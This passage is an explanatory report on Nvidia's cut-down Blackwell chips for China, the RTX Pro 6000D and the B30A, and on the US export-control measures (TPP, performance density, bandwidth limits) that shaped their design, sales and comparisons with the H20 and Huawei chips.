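# Nvidia's Blackwell chips for China: the B30A and the RTX Pro 6000D

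## How chips are measured and what US rules let China buy in 2025

In 2025 the US chip company Nvidia was preparing two less powerful versions of its Blackwell processors, then its newest generation, for sale in China. The B30A was a data-centre chip for training AI models, with about half the performance of Nvidia's flagship, the B300. The RTX Pro 6000D, which some leaks called the B40, was a cheaper card with ordinary graphics memory. Most public information about the two chips comes from press reports, analysts' notes and leaks. Nvidia published no formal specifications for the 6000D, according to Tom's Hardware. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank's case against selling the B30A, warns that the real chip might differ from the reported one in name, architecture or performance. The US government never approved the B30A for export.

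Both designs make sense only against the export rules of that year, and those rules rest on a handful of measurements.

### What a chip's figures measure

A processor die is a single piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Manufacturing equipment can print dies only up to a certain size, and Nvidia's largest chips have reached that limit. Blackwell gets past it by joining two full-size dies with a connection of 10 terabytes per second (TB/s), so that they work as a single processor, according to Nvidia.

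The die does the arithmetic, and separate memory chips store the model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies beside the processor in the same package. GDDR7, the memory used in gaming and workstation graphics cards, is cheaper and slower, and comes as individual chips on the circuit board around the processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

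Bandwidth matters more for running a finished model, called inference, than for training one on data. In training, the chip processes large batches of text at once and uses each weight it fetches in many multiplications, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In inference, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each one.

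The H20, the chip Nvidia was selling in China at the start of 2025, has memory that delivers 4 TB/s. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, so the H20 can read all of it about 57 times a second. Generating each token requires reading the whole model, which limits a single user to at most 57 tokens a second. Each token also takes roughly 140 billion operations, which the H20 could do some 2,100 times a second, so most of its processing power would sit idle. Serving many users at once narrows the gap because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, and processing a long prompt also requires a lot of arithmetic. IFP's rule of thumb that processing power determines training performance and memory bandwidth determines inference speed is therefore a fair first approximation with plenty of exceptions.

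Large models also need many chips working together. NVLink is Nvidia's own high-speed link between its GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors that run most AI work). In Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, NVLink moves 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU, compared with 128 GB/s for PCIe, the standard connection between a card and its server.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. The FP4 format uses 4 bits, FP8 uses 8 and BF16 uses 16. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but reduces accuracy, so a peak figure means little without its precision. Many vendor figures are also for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a regular pattern. This typically doubles the quoted figure. Dense figures exclude this gain. For example, Nvidia's page for a rack of 72 B300-class GPUs lists 720 petaFLOPS (quadrillion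 operations per second) at 8 bits, or 10 per GPU. That figure is sparse, and the dense one is 5 per GPU. The dense figure is not always half the sparse one. At 4 bits, the same rack has 1,440 petaFLOPS sparse and 1,080 dense.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), boils all this down to two numbers. The version in force in 2025 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

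TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Datasheets already count each step as two operations, so TPP is the dense datasheet figure, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. If the result varies by precision, the highest one counts.

The H20 does 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying each figure by its number of bits gives 2,368 both times (296 × 8 and 148 × 16).

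The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which every leading manufacturing process now uses. With a TPP limit alone, a company could get around the rules by selling two small chips in place of one big one. Limiting density as well prevents this, because cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, leaving its density unchanged.

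BIS combined the two measures into four tests. A data-centre chip that met any one of them needed a licence for China:

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a.1 |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a.2 |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b.1 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b.2 |

A full-strength modern AI chip has far more than 5.92 TPP per square millimetre, so the limit that matters for it is 1,600 TPP, and IFP measured the B30A against that limit. The H20 exceeds 1,600 but, at 2,368, is 32 points below the separate 2,400 limit. Its density therefore has to stay under 3.2, which at that TPP requires a die of more than 740 square millimetres. A large die with much of its computing capacity removed would meet these limits. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, by SemiAnalysis,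 a semiconductor research firm that published the H20's details before its launch, describes the chip as straddling the line on both measures.

The rules were looser for products "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Below 4,800 TPP, the controls did not apply to them, whatever their density. At 4,800 or more, they were controlled but could qualify for two licence exceptions, NAC and ACA, which spare the exporter an individual licence.

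These limits applied in 2025. In January 2026, BIS eased its review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's memo *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026).

### The H20 and the B300

The H20 was Nvidia's second answer to US controls. The original test, from October 2022, caught a chip only if it combined a score of 4,800 with links of 600 GB/s or more, as SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 chips to 400 GB/s, left the processing power nearly untouched, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and brought in performance density. Nvidia then did the reverse. It cut the arithmetic and kept the memory and links, since the new rule set no limit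 on either. (BIS began restricting HBM in December 2024, but its control does not cover HBM packaged with a processor whose main function is processing.)

Nvidia seems never to have published a datasheet for the H20. A would-be buyer, 12150073, asked for one on the company's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, and was referred to the sales team. The usual figures come from the trade press, and those used here are from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. They are probably sound, because a TPP just short of 2,400 is what a chip built for the 2023 rule would have. The B300 is better documented, in a long technical post where Nvidia calls it Blackwell Ultra.

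| | H20 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 |
| Dense FP4, trillion operations per second | none | 15,000 |
| Dense FP8 | 296 | 5,000 |
| Dense 16-bit | 148 | 2,500 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 60,000 |
| Memory | 96 GB HBM3 | 288 GB HBM3e |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

The B300's 288 GB of memory is in eight HBM stacks, each twelve layers high. (A correction at the foot of Nvidia's post mentions "12 HBM stacks", apparently a slip for the twelve layers.) The 16-bit figure is the sparse figure on Nvidia's rack page, halved and then divided by 72, and it matches the table kept by Lockwood, whose site collects hardware specifications. All three processing figures are for the version of the chip in Nvidia's large liquid-cooled racks. The version in ordinary eight-GPU servers is about a tenth slower. Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX B300 server (Nvidia,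 2025) lists 108 petaFLOPS of dense FP4 for eight GPUs, or 13.5 each, which lowers the TPP to 54,000.

The B300 is 25 times as powerful as the H20 by TPP, but 17 times as powerful at 8 or 16 bits, the precisions both chips share. The ratios differ only because TPP counts a chip's highest result at any precision, and the B300 has fast 4-bit circuits, while Nvidia lists no 4-bit figure for Hopper chips such as the H20. Nvidia's post presents its 4-bit format mainly as a way to run models efficiently, so the smaller ratio is a better guide for training. TPP inflates the lead of any Blackwell chip over the H20 in the same way.

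The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller. The H20 has half the B300's bandwidth and more than the 3.35 TB/s of the H100, which US rules barred from China. SemiAnalysis found that, as a result, one of Nvidia's new China chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, despite having about 15% of its processing power. The 2023 rule was based only on processing power, so it allowed a chip that was weak for training but very good for inference.

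### The April 2025 restriction and its reversal

The US next restricted exports based on memory bandwidth. On April 9, 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government was concerned about the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. In its May results, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion and H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter.

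BIS imposed the requirement by letter. A letter of this kind binds the company that receives it and leaves the published control list as it was, so the exact limits reached the public second-hand. Intel, which also makes AI chips, told its Chinese clients that a licence was now necessary for any chip with:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more,
- input-output bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) of 1,100 GB/s or more, or
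- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for both together.

Those numbers come from one Financial Times report, which TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) and The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* both relayed. The investment bank Jefferies instead estimated a memory bandwidth cap of 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s, according to The Express Tribune, but it may have mistaken the combined limit for the memory limit. Intel's lower figure looks better supported, because Intel was relaying a limit it had to comply with and the RTX Pro 6000D reportedly has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

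The H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s was almost three times the limit. The combined limit on memory and link bandwidth left a chip with just under 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth about 300 GB/s for its links, enough for a PCIe connection but far too little for NVLink at Hopper speed. In the 70-billion-weight example, a card at the new memory limit would generate 20 tokens a second, compared with 57 for the H20.

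The ban on sales lasted about three months. In mid-July US officials said they would allow H20 sales as part of an understanding with Beijing in trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). BIS approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Critics of the reversal again pointed to the chip's memory. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* quotes a letter from John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in which he wrote that the H20 far outdid anything Chinese companies could make, "particularly in high-bandwidth memory".

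The licence requirement stayed in place, but the US government had become more willing to grant licences, which left Nvidia with two ways to sell Blackwell in China. It designed the RTX Pro 6000D to stay under the reported bandwidth limits. The B30A far exceeded every limit in the rules and could be sold there only if the government made the same kind of exception it had just made for the H20.

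## The RTX Pro 6000D: a graphics-memory card built to fit the limits

Reuters published the first detailed account of the card in late May 2025, about six weeks after the US government restricted the H20. In *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China*, Mo and Potkin (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to sell a Blackwell chip with GDDR7 memory in China for $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20. Their sources expected mass production to begin as early as June. The new chip was cheaper partly because it was easier to make. It did not use CoWoS, the packaging process that Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, uses to place HBM beside a processor.

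### One card, several names

Mo and Potkin's sources said Nvidia was basing the chip on the RTX Pro 6000D, but Reuters could not establish its final name. GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expected it to be called "6000D" or "B40". TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new tweaked-for-China B40 AI GPU expected to race into mass production* (2025) reported that a supplier, ZJK Industrial, also mentioned the B40 in a press release. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) described a cut-down RTX Pro 6000, "formerly B40". By September, Reuters was writing "RTX6000D" and Bloomberg "RTX Pro 6000D". These are almost certainly the same product, since the memory type and timing match.

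It is less clear which chip "B30" refers to, so leaks about it are weak evidence about the 6000D. TrendForce used the name for a separate, stronger chip with HBM. The Information, a technology news site, used it for a China chip that customers could link in groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly developing new AI chip for China that meets export controls*. Tom's Hardware took this to be a GDDR7 design and doubted that the links were NVLink, which Nvidia has left off its consumer-grade dies since the previous generation. But Mo and Potkin had also heard of a second Blackwell chip for China, due to enter production as early as September, and The Information may have meant that one.

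TrendForce expected the card to perform somewhere between the L20 and the L40S, two previous-generation cards, and thought Chinese cloud companies would use it for inference and for training small models. ZJK expected more than 1 million cards to ship by the end of 2025. JPMorgan forecast production of 1.5 million in the second half of the year, and Morgan Stanley estimated that 2 million were in the pipeline, according to a Reuters report published by CP24, *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025).

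### What was on the board

After the card's release, two leaks revealed most of its specifications. A result from Geekbench, a general benchmark, listed 156 processor clusters running at 2,430 MHz, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 6000D “Blackwell Pro For China” Tested*. Each cluster has 128 cores, for a total of 19,968 cores. A teardown video on the Chinese site Bilibili then showed the circuit board. According to Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*, the board has room for 32 memory chips of 3 GB each, but Nvidia fitted only 28. The chips work in pairs, and each pair shares a 32-bit channel to the processor, so the 14 pairs make a 448-bit bus.

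| | RTX Pro 6000D | Full RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor clusters | 156 | 188 |
| Cores | 19,968 | 24,064 |
| GDDR7 memory | 84 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bus | 448 bits | 512 bits |
| Power limit | about 400 W | up to 600 W |

The leaks disagree with Reuters about the memory bandwidth. Reuters reported 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit. Club386 and Wccftech put it at about 1,570, which would break that limit. The calculation is simple:

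Memory bandwidth in GB/s = bus width in bits ÷ 8 × speed per pin in gigabits per second

On a 448-bit bus, memory running at 25 gigabits per second per pin delivers 1,400 GB/s, and memory running at 28 delivers 1,568 GB/s. The dispute is therefore only about the memory's speed, which a photograph of the board can't show. Both websites seem to have assumed 28, the speed of the full card's workstation version, for which Wccftech lists 1,792 GB/s (512 ÷ 8 × 28). The server version is slower. Nvidia's datasheet, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025), lists 1,597 GB/s on the same 512-bit bus, or just under 25 gigabits per second per pin. At that speed, a 448-bit bus delivers 1,397 GB/s, which matches the Reuters figure to within rounding.

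The 6000D also has the server version's fanless cooler, and Club386 itself concludes that the card is a power-limited Server Edition. A later Nvidia card with the same amount of memory has an official bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. The lower bandwidth figure is almost certainly right.

*Nvidia's RTX 6000D aims to restore lost ground in China* (Notebookcheck, 2025) gave an earlier figure of about 1,100 GB/s, taken from the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. This is probably a mix-up, because the article calls it "bidirectional" bandwidth, a term for links between chips, and 1,100 GB/s is also the reported US limit on input-output bandwidth. GF Securities' forecast of 1.7 TB/s, which matched Jefferies' estimate of the US limit on memory bandwidth, was too high.

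### Processing power and its likely ceiling

None of these sources gives the 6000D's AI throughput (Wccftech's table lists it as "TBD"), so its TPP can only be estimated roughly. Nvidia lists 4 petaFLOPS at 4 bits for the full server card, or about 2 without sparsity if that is a sparse figure. The 6000D has about 81% of that card's ordinary 32-bit performance (97 teraFLOPS against 120). If its AI performance fell by the same proportion, its TPP would be about 6,500, based on the 2-petaFLOPS figure.

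That is well above 4,800, where US controls begin even for products not meant for data centres. Unless Nvidia planned to use a licence exception, it had to slow the AI circuits further. heise online's *Cat and mouse* noted in May 2025 that Nvidia would have to throttle the chip if the US still enforced the Biden-era limits on computing power. A TPP just under 4,800 would mean nearly 600 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, twice the H20's 296. If BIS counted the card as a data-centre product, as it might because of the card's server cooler, the limit would be no higher than the H20's level.

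The 6000D's Geekbench score is a poor guide to its speed, especially for AI work. The card scored 390,656 in the OpenCL test, 5% below the full server card and 2% above the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D squeaks ahead of RTX 5090D in Geekbench OpenCL*. But the workstation version of the full card scored lower than the 6000D, at 373,979, despite having a fifth more cores, so the test is unreliable even for comparing general speed. It also runs on the ordinary cores, not the separate circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia's China-only cards usually lose little ordinary performance and much more AI performance.

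### Why it suits small models

The 6000D has nearly as much memory as the H20 (84 GB against 96 GB) but only 35% of its memory bandwidth. It also has no NVLink, so cards have to communicate over PCIe. If the 6000D uses fifth-generation PCIe, as Nvidia lists for the full card, that connection is about a seventh as fast as the H20's NVLink.

The slow links between cards hardly matter for a model that fits on one card. A 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits leaves 14 GB free for the intermediate results it stores while generating text. At 16 bits, it needs 140 GB and at least two cards. The usual way to split it is to put a slice of every layer on each card, so the cards must combine their partial results at every layer for every token. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* notes that Nvidia's documentation recommends doing this only among GPUs joined by NVLink.

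Training puts much more load on the links between cards. The cards have to store the weights, a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections, which commonly take 16 bytes per weight in total. For 70 billion weights, that is about 1,120 GB, or at least 14 cards. The cards also have to share their corrections at every training step. Sending one full set at 16 bits (140 GB) takes more than two seconds over PCIe and about a third of a second over the H20's NVLink. Engineers can hide some of this delay by overlapping it with computation, but the slower link strengthens the case for using the card only on small models.

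### Weak demand and Beijing's order

Nvidia began shipping the card in mid-September 2025, at around 50,000 yuan ($7,000). On September 16 Reuters reported that some major Chinese technology companies had decided not to order it. Two people who knew about the purchasing talks told Reuters that buyers found it expensive for what it did. In tests of samples it was slower than the RTX 5090, which the US bars from China but grey-market dealers sold there for less than half the price.

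The RTX 5090 offered more memory bandwidth for the money than the 6000D. It has 32 GB of memory and 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. At the grey-market price of about $3,500, that is about 510 GB/s per thousand dollars, compared with 200 for the 6000D and about 360 for an H20 at $11,000. The 6000D was ahead only in memory capacity per dollar, with 12 GB per thousand dollars to the 5090's 9, though some resellers were refitting 5090s with 80 GB or more.

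A day later, the Financial Times gave a different explanation. It reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that week to stop testing the 6000D and cancel their orders. The article first referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips, but the newspaper later removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Bloomberg then confirmed the instruction on the 6000D through its own sources in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). There is less evidence about the motive. A source told the Financial Times that regulators increasingly thought domestic chips had caught up, while a fund manager whom Vishnoi and Chan quote in *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says* suspected that the instruction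 was meant as leverage in the trade talks with Washington.

Tom's Hardware seems to go too far in suggesting that the ban might be the real reason for the poor demand, because buyers' complaints rested on sample tests that they had presumably run before the ban. Several companies were interested enough to plan purchases of tens of thousands of cards, but even that many each would have fallen far short of the 1.5 to 2 million that the banks had forecast. An analyst later put the year's production at 900,000 and blamed competition from RTX 5090s, Hopper chips and Chinese chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* (2025).

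Still, the two explanations partly overlap. Chinese officials had already summoned companies to explain their H20 purchases, so buyers may have been wary of ordering anything from Nvidia even before the regulator mentioned this card. Reuters also found that the big companies were waiting for H20 deliveries and hoping that Washington would approve the much more powerful B30A.

### The RTX Pro 5500

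A year later, in September 2026, Nvidia added a very similar card, the RTX Pro 5500, to its website without a press release, and could not make enough of them. The card has 21,760 cores, 84 GB of GDDR7 and 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026). PNY, which sells the card, lists a 416-bit bus, but TechRadar counts 28 memory chips of 3 GB each, the same arrangement that gives the 6000D its 448 bits.

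Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards for over $35 billion, or about $11,400 each. The report, in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), describes the card as compliant with US export rules. According to the report, all Chinese customers together ordered more than 6 million, although one source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Another said partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for.

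In November Bloomberg put the orders at $70 billion and expected Nvidia to deliver "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" over the following months. The orders probably had not risen from $35 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* suggests, because the 6 million cards in the October report would already have cost about $68 billion and the $35 billion covered only three buyers. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that one large buyer projects internally that deliveries will reach 700,000 by the end of 2027, or 12% of the orders. The two delivery estimates are compatible because they cover different periods.

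Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, and orders in a shortage tend to overstate demand, since a customer who expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for more. But one company, Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology, publicly disclosed an order for 20,000 cards and warned that deliveries might be late or incomplete, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*.

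Even if the 5500 orders were much smaller than reported, they show that the 6000D's hardware was not the main problem in 2025. The 5500 has 9% more cores than the 6000D and the same memory, yet costs about 60% more. The competition had since changed. *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the RTX 5090 was selling for more than $8,000 by October 2026. Nvidia had stopped making the 6000D, and the card's price in China had reportedly doubled. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) cites two Reuters sources who said that buyers had also given up hope of stronger chips while computing power stayed scarce. The complaint about price was sound in 2025 because buyers had, or expected to have, better options for the money.

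The effect of Beijing's ban is harder to judge from the new orders. Alibaba and ByteDance, which the regulator had told to cancel their 6000D orders, are unlikely to have asked for so many 5500s unless they expected Beijing to let the cards in. Yet Nvidia was still complaining in November about Chinese limits on imports of US products. Beijing's attitude and the market probably changed together, and the 6000D had been shipping for only a few days when the regulator told companies to cancel, which was too short a time to show how it would have sold otherwise.

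## The B30A: about half of a B300

The B30A never went on sale, and no benchmark result or teardown seems to have leaked. Almost everything written about it comes from a Reuters report of August 19, 2025, which appears in full in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025). Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters the chip would have one die and would probably deliver half the raw computing power of the two-die B300. It would also have HBM and NVLink. The specifications were not final, but Nvidia hoped to give Chinese customers samples in September.

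The report gave no figures for memory size, memory bandwidth, link speed, power use or computing speed at any precision. Nvidia said only that it evaluates "a variety of products for our roadmap". Three days later a reporter asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the B30A. He confirmed the project but none of its specifications when he replied that the company was discussing a possible new chip for China with the Trump administration (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*).

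### Figures from halving the B300

The more detailed numbers in circulation come from halving the B300's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* does this to get 7.5 petaFLOPS of dense FP4, 144 GB of HBM3e in four stacks, and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It lists the power draw as 700 W, with a question mark. It also mentions earlier rumours of a one-die chip for general sale, the B300A, which make the design more plausible. IFP adds that Nvidia would hardly have to change its existing designs and could shift production between the B30A and the B300 with demand.

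The Tom's Hardware table lists sparse 8-bit and 16-bit figures for the B30A (5 and 2.5 petaFLOPS) but dense ones for the H20, so dividing one by the other makes the B30A look 17 times as fast. The B30A's dense figures are half as large, at 2.5 and 1.25 petaFLOPS.

"Half a B300" is imprecise because the B300 comes in versions with different speeds. Half of the slower version, used in eight-GPU servers, would be 6.75 petaFLOPS at 4 bits. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025) gives a much lower estimate of 3.5 petaFLOPS at 4 bits and 1.75 at 8 bits, based on half of a B100, an earlier and slower Blackwell chip.

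*Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025), a second Reuters report, carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites a person with knowledge of purchasing talks who said the B30A promised to be up to six times as powerful as the H20. The lower estimate may explain this figure. Half a B100 would be 5.9 times as powerful as the H20, both by TPP and at 8 bits, whereas half a B300 would beat the H20 by more than that at every precision. The B300 is still the better starting point because two people named it specifically, but the lower figure deserves some weight because it came from someone close to the buyers.

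GF Securities, whose bandwidth forecast for the 6000D was too high, expected a different layout for the B30A. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s B30A ‘Blackwell’ Chip For China Rumored to Feature Dual-Die Design*, GF expected two dies, 141 GB of HBM3e in eight-layer stacks, and 900 GB/s of NVLink. The memory figures don't fit half a B300. Each layer in the B300's stacks holds 3 GB, so an eight-layer stack holds 24 GB, and 141 GB would take six stacks. The H200 has 141 GB in six stacks, so GF may have confused the two products or seen an alternative design.

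Using two dies instead of one would not by itself bring a chip under the performance density limit. IFP notes that Nvidia could also have made a two-die China chip with reduced performance by disabling cores in a B200 or B300. If that chip had a TPP of 30,000 spread over two full-size dies of about 850 square millimetres each, its performance density would still be nearly 18, about three times the limit of 5.92.

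Chinese customers eventually received samples, according to a November 2025 report by The Information cited in Business Recorder's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). By the time of that report, the White House had told other agencies that it would not allow sales, and Nvidia was modifying the design, so the samples may differ from what Nvidia would have sold.

### Is it twelve times an H20?

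IFP's best-known claim about the B30A is that it would be "more than 12 times as powerful as the H20". That figure is the ratio of the two chips' TPPs. Half of the B300's dense FP4 speed is 7,500 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 4 bits gives the B30A a TPP of 30,000, which is 12.7 times the H20's 2,368.

The calculation is correct, but it compares the B30A at 4 bits with the H20 at 8 or 16. Hopper chips have no FP4 mode, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* points out for the H100 and H200. Other measures give very different answers:

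| Measure | H20 | B30A, inferred | Ratio | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 30,000 | 12.7 | export rules |
| Dense FP8, trillion operations per second | 296 | 2,500 | 8.4 | training, reading prompts |
| Dense BF16, trillion operations per second | 148 | 1,250 | 8.4 | training |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 144 GB | 1.5 | model size, number of users |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 1.0 | writing text |

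For training, 8.4 is the better figure, since labs mostly train at 8 or 16 bits. It would be 7.6 if the B30A were half of the slower server version of the B300.

The B30A's advantage over the H20 in running a model depends on the stage of the work. For the same 70-billion-weight model, reading a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1,400 trillion operations, or 4.7 seconds on an H20 at its peak speed. A B30A would need about 0.6 seconds at 8 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. The 4-bit time is 25 times shorter than the H20's, which is double the ratio by TPP, because TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one. NVIDIA says its 4-bit format is often within about 1% of 8-bit accuracy, so many buyers would accept the lower accuracy for the extra speed.

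The advantage disappears for a single user once the model starts generating its answer. Both chips have the same memory bandwidth, which limits each to 57 tokens a second. Storing the weights at 4 bits would double that limit, but Hopper chips can also use 4-bit weights by converting them to a higher precision before the arithmetic.

The B30A again outperforms the H20 when serving many users. After loading the 8-bit model, it has 74 GB left for their conversations, compared with 26 GB on the H20, and it has far more spare computing power to serve them together. "Twelve times" is therefore accurate for the export-control score, but too high for most training and far too high for generating text for one user.

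### Older Nvidia chips and Huawei's

TPP also overstates the B30A's advantage over the chips that US rules had already barred from China. IFP calls the B30A almost twice as powerful as the H100 (about 15,800 TPP) and six times as powerful as the A100 (about 5,000). The H100 has no 4-bit mode either, and at 8 bits the B30A would be only 1.3 times as fast. The A100's score corresponds to about 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a quarter of the B30A's 1,250 trillion. The B30A would still have been by far the most powerful AI chip legally on sale in China.

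With 4-bit work counted, the B30A's TPP of 30,000 would also have been 18.75 times the 1,600 limit. Counting only 8-bit and 16-bit work, its TPP would be 20,000, which is 12.5 times the limit and slightly below the 21,000 threshold that BIS set in January 2026 for easier licence reviews. At 30,000, it would have been too powerful to qualify for those reviews.

Huawei's Ascend 910C was the strongest Chinese chip at the time. According to IFP, the B30A would have 2.2 times the 910C's TPP and 25% more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s against 3.2). TrendForce (2025) puts the 910C at about 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 12,800, so IFP's ratio is about right. At 16 bits, though, the B30A would be only 1.6 times as fast. IFP also estimates that the B30A would deliver 2.9 times as much TPP per dollar, and it describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, which would increase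 the B30A's advantage in practice.

Huawei's flagship for 2026 is the newer Ascend 950. According to the research group Epoch AI, it comes in two variants with the same compute die. The 950PR, for reading prompts, has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026, has 144 GB at 4 TB/s, the same capacity and bandwidth that analysts inferred for the B30A.

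Its processing power is much lower. The fastest version of the 950DT does 2,007 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 1,034 at 8 bits and 547 at 16 bits, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. The B30A would be 3.7, 2.4 and 2.3 times as fast. The 950DT's TPP is about 8,750, less than that of the older 910C, which joins two processors in one package but lacks the 950DT's 8-bit and 4-bit modes. On paper, then, Huawei's newest chip could match a B30A at writing text but would be less than half as fast at training.

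Huawei's marketing has the same problem with numerical precision as IFP's ratio. Huawei advertises its Atlas 350 card, which contains a 950PR, as 2.87 times as fast as the H20 at FP4. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, nobody can verify this because the H20 doesn't support FP4.

### Why halving a chip does little

Labs train large models on thousands of chips at once. They give each group of chips a different batch of text, combine the resulting corrections to the weights, and repeat. A lab with chips half as fast can compensate by buying twice as many, if they are cheap enough and the network can handle the extra traffic.

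The September Reuters report said the B30A would probably cost about double the H20's $10,000 to $12,000, and two people with knowledge of the purchasing talks said Chinese companies considered that a good deal. IFP assumes $22,500, against about $53,000 for a B300. Matching the 8-bit speed of 10,000 B300s would take 20,000 B30As, which would cost $450 million at those prices, less than the $530 million for the B300s. It would take about 169,000 H20s, which would cost $1.9 billion at $11,000 each, so cutting a chip's speed limits a buyer much more when the price doesn't fall with it.

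For the same reason, comparing systems by size can mislead. Huawei sells the 910C in a 384-chip system, the CloudMatrix 384, which does about 307 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. A rack of 72 B30As would do 90 petaFLOPS, but a buyer could connect four such racks to exceed the CloudMatrix's total.

Cards are only part of a cluster's cost, and twice as many cards need more servers, cables and switches. IFP estimated the total for a B30A cluster with the same peak processing power and memory bandwidth as a B300 cluster:

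- **Servers: 1.1 times the cost.** An eight-GPU B30A server would cost about $293,000, or 55% of the $530,000 for a B300 server, and the lab needs two for every one.
- **Networking: 2 times.** The cost rises in proportion to the number of GPUs.
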